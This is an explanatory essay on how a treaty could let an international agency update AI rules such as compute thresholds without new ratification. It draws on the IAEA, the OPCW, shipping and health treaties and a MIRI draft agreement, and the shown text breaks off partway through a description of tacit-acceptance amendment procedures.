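# How a treaty can let an international agency update AI rules without new ratification

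## Treaties, ratification and delegated authority

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Governments have used treaties to control chemical and nuclear weapons, and a growing number of governments now want one for artificial intelligence (AI). An AI treaty with any force would probably contain technical rules. The usual proposal is a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. A threshold that is sensible today may be a poor one next year, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation. Amending a treaty usually takes much longer than a year.

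States can agree on a procedure for updating a rule instead of agreeing on every future number. The treaty sets the rule, names an international body and gives that body power to revise parts of the rule within limits. Two agencies already work partly like this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies nuclear safeguards, which use accounting, reporting and inspection to check that states do not use nuclear material for weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC).

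### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Negotiators agree on a treaty's text and adopt it by consensus or by a vote. If a conference has not agreed on its own voting rule, a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting is enough, according to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties Handbook* (2003). Adoption fixes the wording but does not yet oblige any state to follow the treaty's main rules.

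Signature comes next and creates only a light duty. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how treaties work, a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must not do anything that would defeat its object and purpose. The full obligations apply only after ratification, the formal act by which a state agrees to be bound, usually after approval at home. In the United States, the president may ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present have approved it. In China, the standing committee of the national legislature decides. Some signatures never lead to ratification. The United States signed the Vienna Convention itself in 1970 and has not ratified it, although it accepts much of the content as customary law.

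A ratified treaty has no effect until it enters into force, which normally happens once a set number of states have ratified it. The CWC, which needed 65 ratifications, opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. From then on, it bound only the states that had ratified it.

The conditions for all this are usually near the end of a treaty, in the final clauses and the articles on amendment and the status of annexes. (An annex is a part of a treaty that holds technical detail and may have its own, easier amendment procedure.) Under the Vienna Convention, a few final clauses apply from the day the treaty is adopted, because states could not otherwise sign or ratify it. A power to revise rules is not normally among them. An agency can therefore start updating numbers only after the treaty enters into force. If the Chemical Weapons Convention had contained a compute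 threshold, the figure would have been four years old before anyone had authority to change it.

### What happens when only some states accept a change

An amendment changes the main text of a treaty and legally counts as a new agreement. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it.

Suppose ten states have ratified a treaty capping training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, and seven of them accept an amendment lowering the cap to 10²⁵. The lower cap now applies among the seven. The old cap still applies between the seven and the other three, and among those three. Ten states make 45 pairs, so the new cap covers 21 pairs and the old one covers 24. A state that joins later becomes a party to the amended treaty unless it declares otherwise, but the unamended text governs its relations with the three states that did not accept the amendment.

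This is a minor problem for many subjects, but for AI it could make the amendment ineffective. A developer barred from carrying out a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one of the seven states could rent a data centre in one of the three, and the seven would have no legal grounds for complaint against the host state.

Article 40, however, applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so drafters can choose another procedure, and some have. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a UN agency, oversees an agreement among states in South-West Asia on controlling the desert locust. FAO records show that one set of amendments to it took effect for all parties as soon as the FAO Council, which includes only some of the organisation's members, approved them. The example shows that a state can legally agree beforehand to changes it will not separately ratify. Locust control is a modest subject, though,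 and the example is not evidence that nuclear powers would accept the same terms for AI.

### Delegated authority and its three kinds

Delegated authority is power that a treaty gives an international body to make decisions within stated limits. A state that ratifies the treaty consents to the procedure and, in advance, to whatever the procedure later produces. Critics can fairly object that a parliament that approved a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP has never considered one of 10²⁵. The strength of this objection depends on how narrowly the treaty defines the power and whether a state can opt out of a revision it dislikes. Some treaties let a revision take effect unless enough states object, and some allow a single state to exempt itself.

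A treaty may authorize an agency to carry out rules, interpret them or make new ones. The same hypothetical cap of 10²⁶ FLOP illustrates the difference.

An agency that *carries out* rules collects reports, sends inspectors and compares what they find with a standard that states have already fixed. IAEA inspectors do this when they check a country's uranium against its declared stock. An AI agency would similarly verify that a training run stayed below the cap.

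*Interpreting* a treaty means deciding questions that its text doesn't settle. For example, developers often train one model on data generated by another. A company might use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate the data and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the training itself. If both amounts count, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the company has broken the rule, but if only the training counts, it is well within the rule. Somebody has to decide which amounts count, and that decision doesn't change the treaty's wording.

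*Making* rules means changing the content of the obligation, for example by lowering the cap to 10²⁵ or adding a duty to test models before release. States guard this power most closely because it can impose duties on them that did not exist when they ratified the treaty.

The power to interpret rules overlaps with the power to make them. A ruling that generated data counts burdens the company in the example as much as a lower cap would have. States that withhold the power to make rules may still give the agency much of that power by letting it interpret them, unless they also keep interpretation for themselves or make the agency's readings advisory.

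The kind of decision a body makes does not determine whether the decision is binding. A body can be responsible for drafting new rules but issue them only as recommendations, which no one is obliged to follow. Several AI institutions are in that position in late 2026.

### The organs of an agency

Most agencies of this sort have three organs. One is the conference, where every party to the treaty has a seat and normally one vote. At the OPCW and the IAEA, the conference meets in regular session once a year, which suits budgets and broad policy better than urgent technical decisions.

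A smaller body of states, the executive council, supervises the agency between conferences. The OPCW's council has 41 members, elected by the conference for two-year terms, with seats divided among the world's regions. The IAEA's equivalent, the Board of Governors, has 35 members. The outgoing board picks 13 of them, chiefly for how advanced their nuclear technology is, and the conference elects the other 22. A state with a large nuclear industry can therefore count on a seat. The CWC gives no such formal assurance to states with large chemical industries, although it requires the regions to take the size of that industry into account.

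The secretariat is the agency's permanent staff, led by a director-general. Staff are not allowed to take instructions from their own governments. The secretariat includes the inspectors and most of the people who understand the technical detail. It rarely votes on the rules, but the governments that do vote often depend on its analysis.

### AI agreements in late 2026

No AI agreement, in force or awaiting ratification, is known to let an international body revise binding rules. Only two agreements have reached the stage of signature and ratification. The rest are proposals or forums for discussion.

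The older of the two is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and it let non-European countries join the negotiations. By late October 2026, the EU and 20 states, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, had signed the convention, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Only the EU had ratified it, which it did on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

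The convention is therefore still some way from taking effect. Its text requires five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, followed by a waiting period of at least three months (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. Even if four more signatories, including three member states, ratified before the end of December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until April 2027.

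Its amendment clause, Article 28, is stricter than the Vienna default. A party, the conference or the Committee of Ministers (which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's member states) may propose an amendment. The Committee then decides whether to approve it, after hearing the conference's opinion if the conference did not propose it. An approved amendment enters into force thirty days after every party has accepted it. If seven of the ten states in the example above accepted an amendment, it would bind those seven under the Vienna default but none of them under Article 28. A single government could block the amendment indefinitely by not accepting it.

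The conference cannot bypass this either. Under Article 23 it consults, exchanges information, considers possible amendments and recommends how to interpret and apply the convention. The decisions it can make for the parties are largely procedural, such as the format of the reports they must file. Of the three kinds of authority, it has little beyond an advisory role in interpretation.

The convention contains little that would go out of date, since it sets no compute threshold and lists no forbidden systems. Each party must "adopt or maintain measures" towards broad aims such as transparency, accountability and reliability, and each party judges for itself whether some uses of AI call for a ban. This generality keeps the text current, but it leaves the hard technical choices to the governments that the treaty is supposed to constrain. The preamble refers to possible "further instruments"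 on specific issues. If these were new treaties, states would have to ratify each one.

The second agreement founds the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese initiative with its seat in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 states signed it there on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify it, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). China was the first state to ratify, and WAICO had 38 founding members by then, as 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported three days later in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

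Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who has gone through the agreement's articles, notes that three ratifications are enough to bring it into force. WAICO has two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. Despite its name, the Council appears to be a conference in the sense used above, since its quorum is two-thirds of all member states. It decides by consensus or, if every effort at consensus fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

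A two-thirds voting rule does not necessarily give the Council power to legislate. The rule determines how a decision passes, and something else in the treaty has to determine whether the decision obliges members to change their conduct. The Council's known tasks include admitting members, approving donations and setting contributions. On AI itself, the organisation is to "align and coordinate" strategies, governance rules and technical standards, which suggests cooperation between governments that keep their own rules. The Chinese foreign ministry describes its focus as practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. Magliveras thinks WAICO might nonetheless produce binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty, but cites no article authorising it to do so. Without such an article, members would presumably have to accept those principles by some separate act.

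The United Nations has a forum on AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and an advisory body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but neither can bind a state. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the Panel released a preliminary report there, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). A separate group of government experts is discussing a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject.

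During the General Assembly in September, more than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, supporting binding international oversight of frontier AI models (the most capable ones) by governments rather than by the companies themselves. The declaration did not create a body to carry out this oversight. On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A Secretary-General can urge states to negotiate but cannot compel them to, and Guterres is about to leave office, so the deadline will arrive under his successor.

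Singapore came closest to naming a legal form. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also saw a possible need for an institution to set common technical standards for AI, citing the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, as examples. He did not specify whether such standards would bind states or who could change them.

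A treaty called a "framework convention" may still need new ratification when rules are added or changed. The best-known example, the UN climate convention of 1992, laid down principles and created a yearly conference, but binding targets for cutting emissions came only with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The protocol was a new treaty that each state had to ratify separately, and the United States never did. An AI convention designed the same way would require another round of ratification for every compute threshold, unless its drafters included a power of revision in the original text.

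## Sorting AI rules by how soon they will need changing

An agency should be able to revise only parts of a treaty. Few states would ratify an agreement whose purpose an agency could rewrite, but a treaty would be unworkable if parliaments had to approve every change to a camera specification. A drafter's first task is therefore to list the rules and decide whether each belongs in the treaty text, an annex, or an agency document. The treaty text is the hardest to change. An annex can be easier to change while still leaving the decision with governments. An agency document, such as an inspection manual or a list of approved equipment, is easier still because the agency can reissue it without changing the treaty.

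The choice depends mostly on how fast the facts behind a rule change, how much money, secrecy or freedom of action states would lose if the rule changed, and whether the question is technical or political. As a rough test, a question is technical if engineers from rival countries would agree on the answer given the same data. They would probably agree on how to measure a data centre's power use, but how much risk of catastrophe a country should tolerate is a political question.

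A rule should go in the treaty text if the relevant facts change slowly and changing the rule would be difficult and political. It can go in an agency document if the facts change quickly and each change to the rule is easy and technical. An annex suits rules that will need changing within a few years but matter enough for governments to want a say. Many important AI rules are harder to place because they become outdated quickly but are also difficult to change. A drafter can often split such a rule, putting the duty in the treaty text ("no training run above the threshold") and the threshold figure in an annex.

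*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft to try this on. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. States must also keep any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared, monitored facility.

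The draft puts these figures among the definitions in Article II and lets the agency's technical body change them. Scher and colleagues call the numbers guesses and say that such details might well sit outside a real agreement, but they kept them in the text to make it feel concrete. That is reasonable in an illustration, but a real treaty should not put the numbers there. Article XIV defines an amendment as a revision to the main body, which includes Article II, so a state that disliked a lower cap could argue that the technical body had amended the treaty without authority. Article XIV answers this objection by also allowing the technical body to change "specific definitions", but moving the numbers to an annex would avoid the argument altogether.

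### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Suppose the cap is C FLOP and the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of r each year. After L years, a run of C FLOP achieves what would have taken C × rᴸ FLOP at the start. If a revision arrives L years late, capability under the cap has grown as if states had raised the cap by a factor of rᴸ. The revision has to lower the cap to C / rᴸ to restore the original strictness.

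With the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, an r of 10 and a delay of two years, the factor is 10², or 100. A developer who stays within the cap can by then train a model that would originally have needed 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about the scale of the largest training runs at the start of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Restoring the cap's original effect would mean lowering it to 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform that much computation in roughly a week, and their draft leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. At the outset, the same cluster would have needed about two years to train an equally capable model.

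The factor depends heavily on r:

| Yearly efficiency gain (r) | 3 months late | 1 year late | 2 years late | 4 years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 3 | 9 | 81 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 50 | 2,500 | 6,250,000 |

Four years is about how long the Chemical Weapons Convention took to go from signature to entry into force.

Nobody knows r precisely. The figure of 3 that Scher and colleagues use comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6 and a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 for models released between 2023 and 2025,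 including post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful one. Ho's best guess, published in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is about 10, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. In August 2026, Barnett's *The Closing Window* still cited estimates from 3 to 60.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates to get a newer and lower figure of 0.92 log points of growth a year, a factor of about 2.5. He gives most weight to inference, the computation used to run a model after training. His main source tracks the fall in the inference compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. This rate has little bearing on a cap on training, but it matters for the limit on unmonitored clusters, because the same sixteen chips could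 do about two and a half times as much AI work with each passing year.

Most estimates of r for training rely on one of two methods. Some researchers choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. Others fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and release date. Both methods have little data to work with, since companies often keep their training compute secret and popular benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Ho mentions fitted lines that imply gains of 30,000 times a year, which nobody believes. He also notes that a gain of 10 times a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although their designs are not very different. He suspects that better training data accounts for much of the gain.

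Scale may account for some of the rest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) experimentally compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. The study's efficiency gains come to about 2.2 times a year when extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, although the extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude. If the finding holds, some of the measured progress came from running a few good ideas at ever larger scale. A cap that stopped runs from growing would then also stop part of that progress, and r under a working treaty could be well below 10.

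The draft tries to push r lower still by restricting research that makes training more efficient. If r were exactly 1, rᴸ would stay at 1 and the cap would never need lowering. Relying on that seems unwise, because Scher and colleagues expect some progress despite the ban. Under their draft, the agency would test the models that states may still train, partly to see whether the thresholds need revising.

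The formula also indicates how soon a fixed cap will need changing, because effective compute under the cap doubles every ln 2 / ln r years. That is a year if r is 2, about seven and a half months if r is 3, and between three and four months if r is 10. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that earlier proposals differ on how often to revise thresholds. Miotti and Wasil want states to meet at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler, writing about regulation in general, suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. If r is 10 and states meet once a year, capability would grow between meetings as much as if the cap had risen tenfold.

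A fast procedure can keep the cap in the annex up to date, but that is little use once a violation fits inside an ordinary building. As the cap falls, the illegal facilities that inspectors have to find become smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that monitoring declared sites and tracking newly made chips would still work at low thresholds, but that finding hidden stocks of existing chips would not. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

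### How slow ordinary amendment has been

If the number stayed in the main text, changing it could take as long as amending a nuclear treaty. In 2005 the parties to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material agreed to extend it to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use. The amendment entered into force almost eleven years later, in May 2016 (Energy Jobline, 2025). Over eleven years, even an r of 2 gives a factor of about 2,000.

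The IAEA has waited longer for an amendment to Article VI of its Statute that would enlarge its Board of Governors. The General Conference approved the amendment on 1 October 1999, but it takes effect only when two-thirds of the member states have accepted it, which meant 120 states in mid-2025. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) lists 68 acceptances, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* adds Niger in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026. No later acceptance is known, so after 27 years the amendment has 70 acceptances and is still 50 short.

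Forty-one of the 70 states accepted the amendment by the end of 2004, and only ten have accepted it since the start of 2015. At the recent pace, it would need another half-century or more. Pressure has not helped much. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advocates for Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States* (2023) reported that Kazakhstan and other states outside the agency's regional groups prompted the General Conference to again urge members to ratify promptly in 2023. Six states have accepted the amendment since then. Neither the United States nor China has accepted it.

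The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, has never been amended. Its parties hold a review conference every five years and agree by consensus on changes to how they apply the treaty. The text has lasted partly because it contains little technical detail. Specific inspection rules are in separate agreements between the IAEA and each state.

These cases are an imperfect guide to AI. Seats on a governing board affect how much power states have, and a government that ignores the Article VI amendment faces no obvious consequence. States frightened by a new AI system might ratify a lower cap much faster. But an ordinary amendment procedure has no deadline, and a drafter cannot assume that states will be frightened enough to ratify quickly.

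### Sorting the draft's rules

Applied to the main rules in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the three tests give roughly this result:

| Rule | How fast the facts change | Cost of a change to states | Technical or political | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | Slowly | Very high | Political | Treaty text |
| Training thresholds (10²⁴ and 10²² FLOP) | Within months | High | Both | Duty in the text, numbers in an annex |
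| Cluster limit (16 H100-equivalents) | Within a year or two | High | Both | Duty in the text, number in an annex |
| Boundary of restricted research | Unpredictably | Very high | Both | Categories in an annex, rulings on single techniques in an agency document |
| List of approved training methods | Constantly | Low for each entry | Mostly technical | Agency document |
| Inspection protocols | With each new tool | Usually low | Mostly technical | Right of access in the text, methods in an agency document |

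The purpose clause, Article I, commits each party not to develop or deploy superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. This definition contains no number, so it will not go out of date when chips improve. Changing it would also change what states had agreed to.

Changing the training thresholds has large consequences, even though they look technical. Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP must give the agency access to all the training code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Lowering the threshold to 10²¹ would impose this on many more universities and small companies. The right starting value is also uncertain. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation starts at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. States would probably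 want to correct their first guess even if efficiency didn't improve. Domestic law already offers a model in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's since-revoked 2023 executive order on AI, which both set a threshold and named an official body that could revise it.

The method of counting operations should be set in the same place as the threshold. The draft counts either the total operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. If that formula were in a staff manual and the threshold were in an annex, staff could tighten or loosen the cap without a vote by changing how they count. The unit for chips is less of a problem because one "H100-equivalent" is a fixed amount of computing power, which will stay the same even after H100s fall out of use.

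Scher and colleagues chose a cluster limit of 16 chips partly because very few individuals own that many. They think it may have to drop to 8, which at 2025 prices would make states find and register clusters worth about $250,000 instead of $500,000. They say data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but searching may become quite difficult below 100. Lowering the limit would therefore mean more intrusive searches at home, so governments will want to vote on it.

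The definition of restricted research is the hardest rule to place. Article VIII covers research that makes general-purpose training much more powerful or efficient, allows training to be spread across sites to escape monitoring, or improves chip manufacturing or design. A division of the agency classifies each restricted activity as controlled, meaning that states must monitor it, or prohibited. The division may also change the definition of restricted research. States must penalise researchers who break the rules, so a change to the definition can make lawful work an offence.

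There is a good argument for letting the agency move quickly here, because the next invention on the scale of the Transformer may come with little warning. Ho's 2024 study estimated the gain from the Transformer at 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. But the power in the draft is broader than it needs to be for this purpose. An annex could define the categories, leaving the agency to decide whether a particular technique falls into one of them. The draft is also inconsistent. Article III's general list of the articles under which the technical body may propose changes omits Article VIII, although Article VIII and an emergency clause both presuppose that power. Because so much is at stake for researchers, negotiators would need to settle expressly whether the body has it.

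The list of approved training methods becomes stricter if nobody updates it, unlike a cap, which becomes looser. Monitored runs may use only techniques on the list, so anything new is forbidden until the agency adds it, and developers of harmless medical software could wait years for approval. That is a strong reason to keep the list in an agency document, which specialists can update every week if necessary.

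Inspection rules divide fairly cleanly into technical methods, which engineers can mostly handle, and access rules, which governments should decide. The draft suggests cameras, power measurements, mechanisms built into chips and the rerunning of declared workloads, and it lets the technical body choose among these methods and update them. Governments should decide whether foreign inspectors may enter at all, and how quickly. The draft gives a state 24 hours to open a suspected site and allows at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country. These numbers won't go out of date as algorithms improve, and they limit how far a state must expose its secrets, so they belong in the treaty text, or at least in an annex that is hard to change.

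### Whether compute is the right thing to list

All this assumes that training compute is worth limiting. Critics argue that it is a poor measure of danger. If they are right, a treaty could keep its compute limit up to date and still fail to address the risk.

The link between compute and capability is an observed regularity, not a law of nature, and capability is only loosely tied to harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that any threshold also draws a sharp line through a risk that varies continuously. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists ways developers may get around a threshold, including distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), fine-tuning an existing model, and splitting a run across reporting boundaries. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of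 the training compute.

Inference is probably the bigger gap. Many recent models do better on hard problems when they run for longer, without extra training. Yet *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing threshold regimes it surveys attaches any obligation to inference. It still describes training thresholds as useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

Compute is most defensible in that more modest role. A developer can estimate a training run's FLOP before starting it, and large runs need specialised chips that only a few manufacturers make. Other measures are harder to use. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Heim and Koessler consider a model's architecture hard to quantify and find no standard way to measure the amount and quality of training data. The number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, tends to rise with training compute but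 is harder to monitor.

A treaty could instead list dangerous AI capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, acquiring weapons, deceiving people or self-replicating. Such a list would be closer to what governments fear, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer it, but they object that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. A test can reveal a dangerous capability only once the model exists, and Barnett argues that a state could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. The tests are also immature. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that they cannot certify a system as safe, and a model that answers biology questions well may still be no help to an amateur trying to make a weapon.

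A third option is to describe levels of risk in words. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose "tolerable" and "unacceptable" levels, and would prohibit development beyond the unacceptable level until adequate safeguards exist. These terms would rarely need revising, but someone would have to decide which models they covered, which could be as contentious as setting a numerical threshold.

Rules based on compute and rules based on capability work better together than either does alone. The compute threshold can determine which training runs need permission, and tests during and after those runs can show whether the threshold is in the right place. A general ban in addition to the lists, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would cover dangers that nobody thought to list. A combined system would also be easier to sort by how soon each part will need changing. The ability to help a novice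 build a biological weapon will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, however little compute it takes by then, so a list of forbidden capabilities could go in the treaty text or a rarely changed annex. The tests for those capabilities belong in an agency document because they will go out of date almost as fast as the models do.

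## Choosing how a revision becomes binding on states

A treaty that puts a number in an annex still needs a procedure for making revisions to that number binding. Existing treaties use several procedures, which differ mainly in what a state must do before a revision binds it. They range from the most cautious, in which every state must ratify the revision, to the least cautious, in which an agency issues an order and states must comply at once.

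The effect of a procedure depends heavily on how it treats governments that don't respond. There are usually many, because most revisions matter little to most countries. Suppose a treaty has 90 parties and its conference proposes a lower compute cap. Forty states accept it, 20 object and 30 do nothing.

| Procedure | What doing nothing counts as | States that the lower cap binds |
|---|---|---|
| Each state ratifies for itself | Refusal | 40 |
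| Ratification by two-thirds binds everyone | Refusal | None (60 acceptances needed) |
| Opt-out | Acceptance | 70 |
| Tacit acceptance, unless one-third object | Acceptance | 90, or 70 if objectors may also opt out |
| Two-thirds majority vote | Abstention | 90 (40 of the 60 votes cast) |
| Temporary agency order | Nothing, since nobody asks | 90, until the order lapses |

The governments hold the same views in every row, yet the cap binds anywhere from none of them to all 90.

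### Ratification by each state

The Vienna Convention's default is that a revision binds only the states that ratify it. Treaties usually also require a minimum number of ratifications before the revision takes effect for any state. This procedure gives a revision the most legitimacy, because each state's parliament can review the new rule before it binds that state. It suits revisions that change a treaty's purpose or add new kinds of duty.

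How quickly an amendment takes effect depends heavily on how many states must accept it. Early shipping treaties usually required acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, which could be more states than the treaty had needed to enter into force. According to *Conventions*, published by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) between 1966 and 1973, and none gained enough acceptances. In 1974 governments gave up and negotiated a new convention that included the changes.

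The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has done better with amendments that need only 20 ratifications to enter into force. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline*, the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, on refrigerants called HFCs, in October 2016, and it entered into force in January 2019. But a low minimum does not make the remaining states ratify sooner. The protocol's four earlier amendments did not bind all 197 parties until 2014, fifteen years after the parties adopted the last of them.

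A framework convention followed by protocols applies the same procedure in two stages, so a state can join the framework without accepting the limits in a protocol, as the United States did with the Kyoto Protocol. This method worked for the ozone treaties. Governments agreed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later (United Nations, 2018), and every country eventually ratified both.

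The strongest argument for a framework treaty is that cautious governments can join before anyone knows what the limits should be. States also need not ratify each change to those limits. The Montreal Protocol, for example, has a faster procedure for tightening limits, which states had to ratify only once.

### Ratification by a set number of states

A treaty can instead provide that once enough states have ratified a change, it binds the others too. i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention* shows that the IMO's own constitution works this way. The organisation circulates a proposed amendment at least six months before its Assembly considers it, and the Assembly adopts it by a two-thirds majority. The amendment comes into force for all members twelve months after two-thirds of them have accepted it.

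A state that joins agrees to be bound by any change that two-thirds of the members accept. Until that many have accepted, every government that does nothing helps to block the change. The advantage is that all members have the same text, which is necessary for an organisation's internal rules because a council can't have 40 seats for some members and 52 for others.

This rule is slow even when no state objects to the change. In November 1991 the IMO's Assembly approved an amendment to write one of its existing committees into its constitution. The amendment took effect in December 2008, seventeen years later. The Assembly adopted another set of amendments in December 2021, which i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* lists as not yet in force. A similar rule has stalled the IAEA's amendment on the size of its Board of Governors. This would be the worst option for a compute cap,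 because it is as slow as ordinary ratification and the revision binds no state in the meantime.

### Opting out

Under an opt-out procedure, the conference adopts a revision, the agency notifies every party, and the revision binds each state that doesn't reject it by a deadline.

The International Health Regulations, which are binding rules on stopping the spread of disease across borders, use this method. The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopt amendments at their yearly assembly. After the director-general notifies states of an amendment, they have ten months to reject it or enter a reservation. It takes effect for the rest twelve months after the notification. A state that does not object may still have considered the amendment carefully. The British government spent the ten months reviewing the 2024 amendments across departments, according to UK Parliament records, and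 did not object.

Those amendments have strained the procedure. The assembly adopted them by consensus on 1 June 2024, and the director-general notified states on 19 September, so states had until 19 July 2025 to object. The United States rejected them on 18 July. In a joint statement published by HHS, the US health department, Secretaries Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Marco Rubio complained of vague terms and of "unwarranted interference with our national sovereign right to make health policy". They also pointed out that the amendments would have bound the country even though it was leaving the WHO. An earlier US administration had helped start the process by proposing a broad package of changes in January 2022. A government that supports an amendment at a conference may lose an election before the deadline to object, and its successor may reject the amendment.

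Ten other states rejected the amendments, among them Germany, Canada and Brazil. Seven of the eleven said they did so because their parliaments had to approve new obligations first, and they intended to withdraw their rejections afterwards. States had eighteen months to object until 2022, when the assembly shortened the period to speed up amendments. Some governments apparently responded by rejecting the amendments before seeking parliamentary approval.

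As a result, states are not all bound by the same rules at the same time. Four states had rejected the shorter timetable, so the 2024 amendments were not due to take effect for them until September 2026. The amendments also created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and it is unclear how declaring one would work for states that have not accepted it.

The Whaling Convention of 1946 has an older and faster version of this procedure. Its catch limits are in an annex called the schedule, which the International Whaling Commission can amend by a three-quarters majority of votes cast. An amendment takes effect 90 days after governments are notified of it. If any government objects in that time, the amendment is delayed for everyone by another 90 days, so that the others can decide whether they still want to be bound when a competitor is not. It then applies to every government that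 has not objected.

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero. Norway objected, which allowed it to resume commercial whaling legally in 1993. Iceland had not objected, but it left the convention in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that exempted it from the ban.

The best argument for opt-outs is that they let ambitious measures pass. A government that can exempt itself has less reason to fight a proposal, and the ban on commercial whaling might never have passed without that right. Opt-outs do little harm where partial compliance is useful. Reports of outbreaks from 180 countries are valuable even if a dozen others send none. But exemptions could undermine a compute cap, because developers could move their training runs to an exempt state. For AI, an opt-out would be safer for incident reports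 or paperwork than for the cap.

### Tacit acceptance

Tacit acceptance also treats a state that does nothing as agreeing, but it lets a large enough group of objectors stop a revision for everyone. The IMO devised it after the failure of the SOLAS amendments. Article 16 of the main treaty on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL, sets out the steps, and South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986) reproduces the text:

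1. The IMO circulates a proposed amendment at least six months before the responsible committee considers it.
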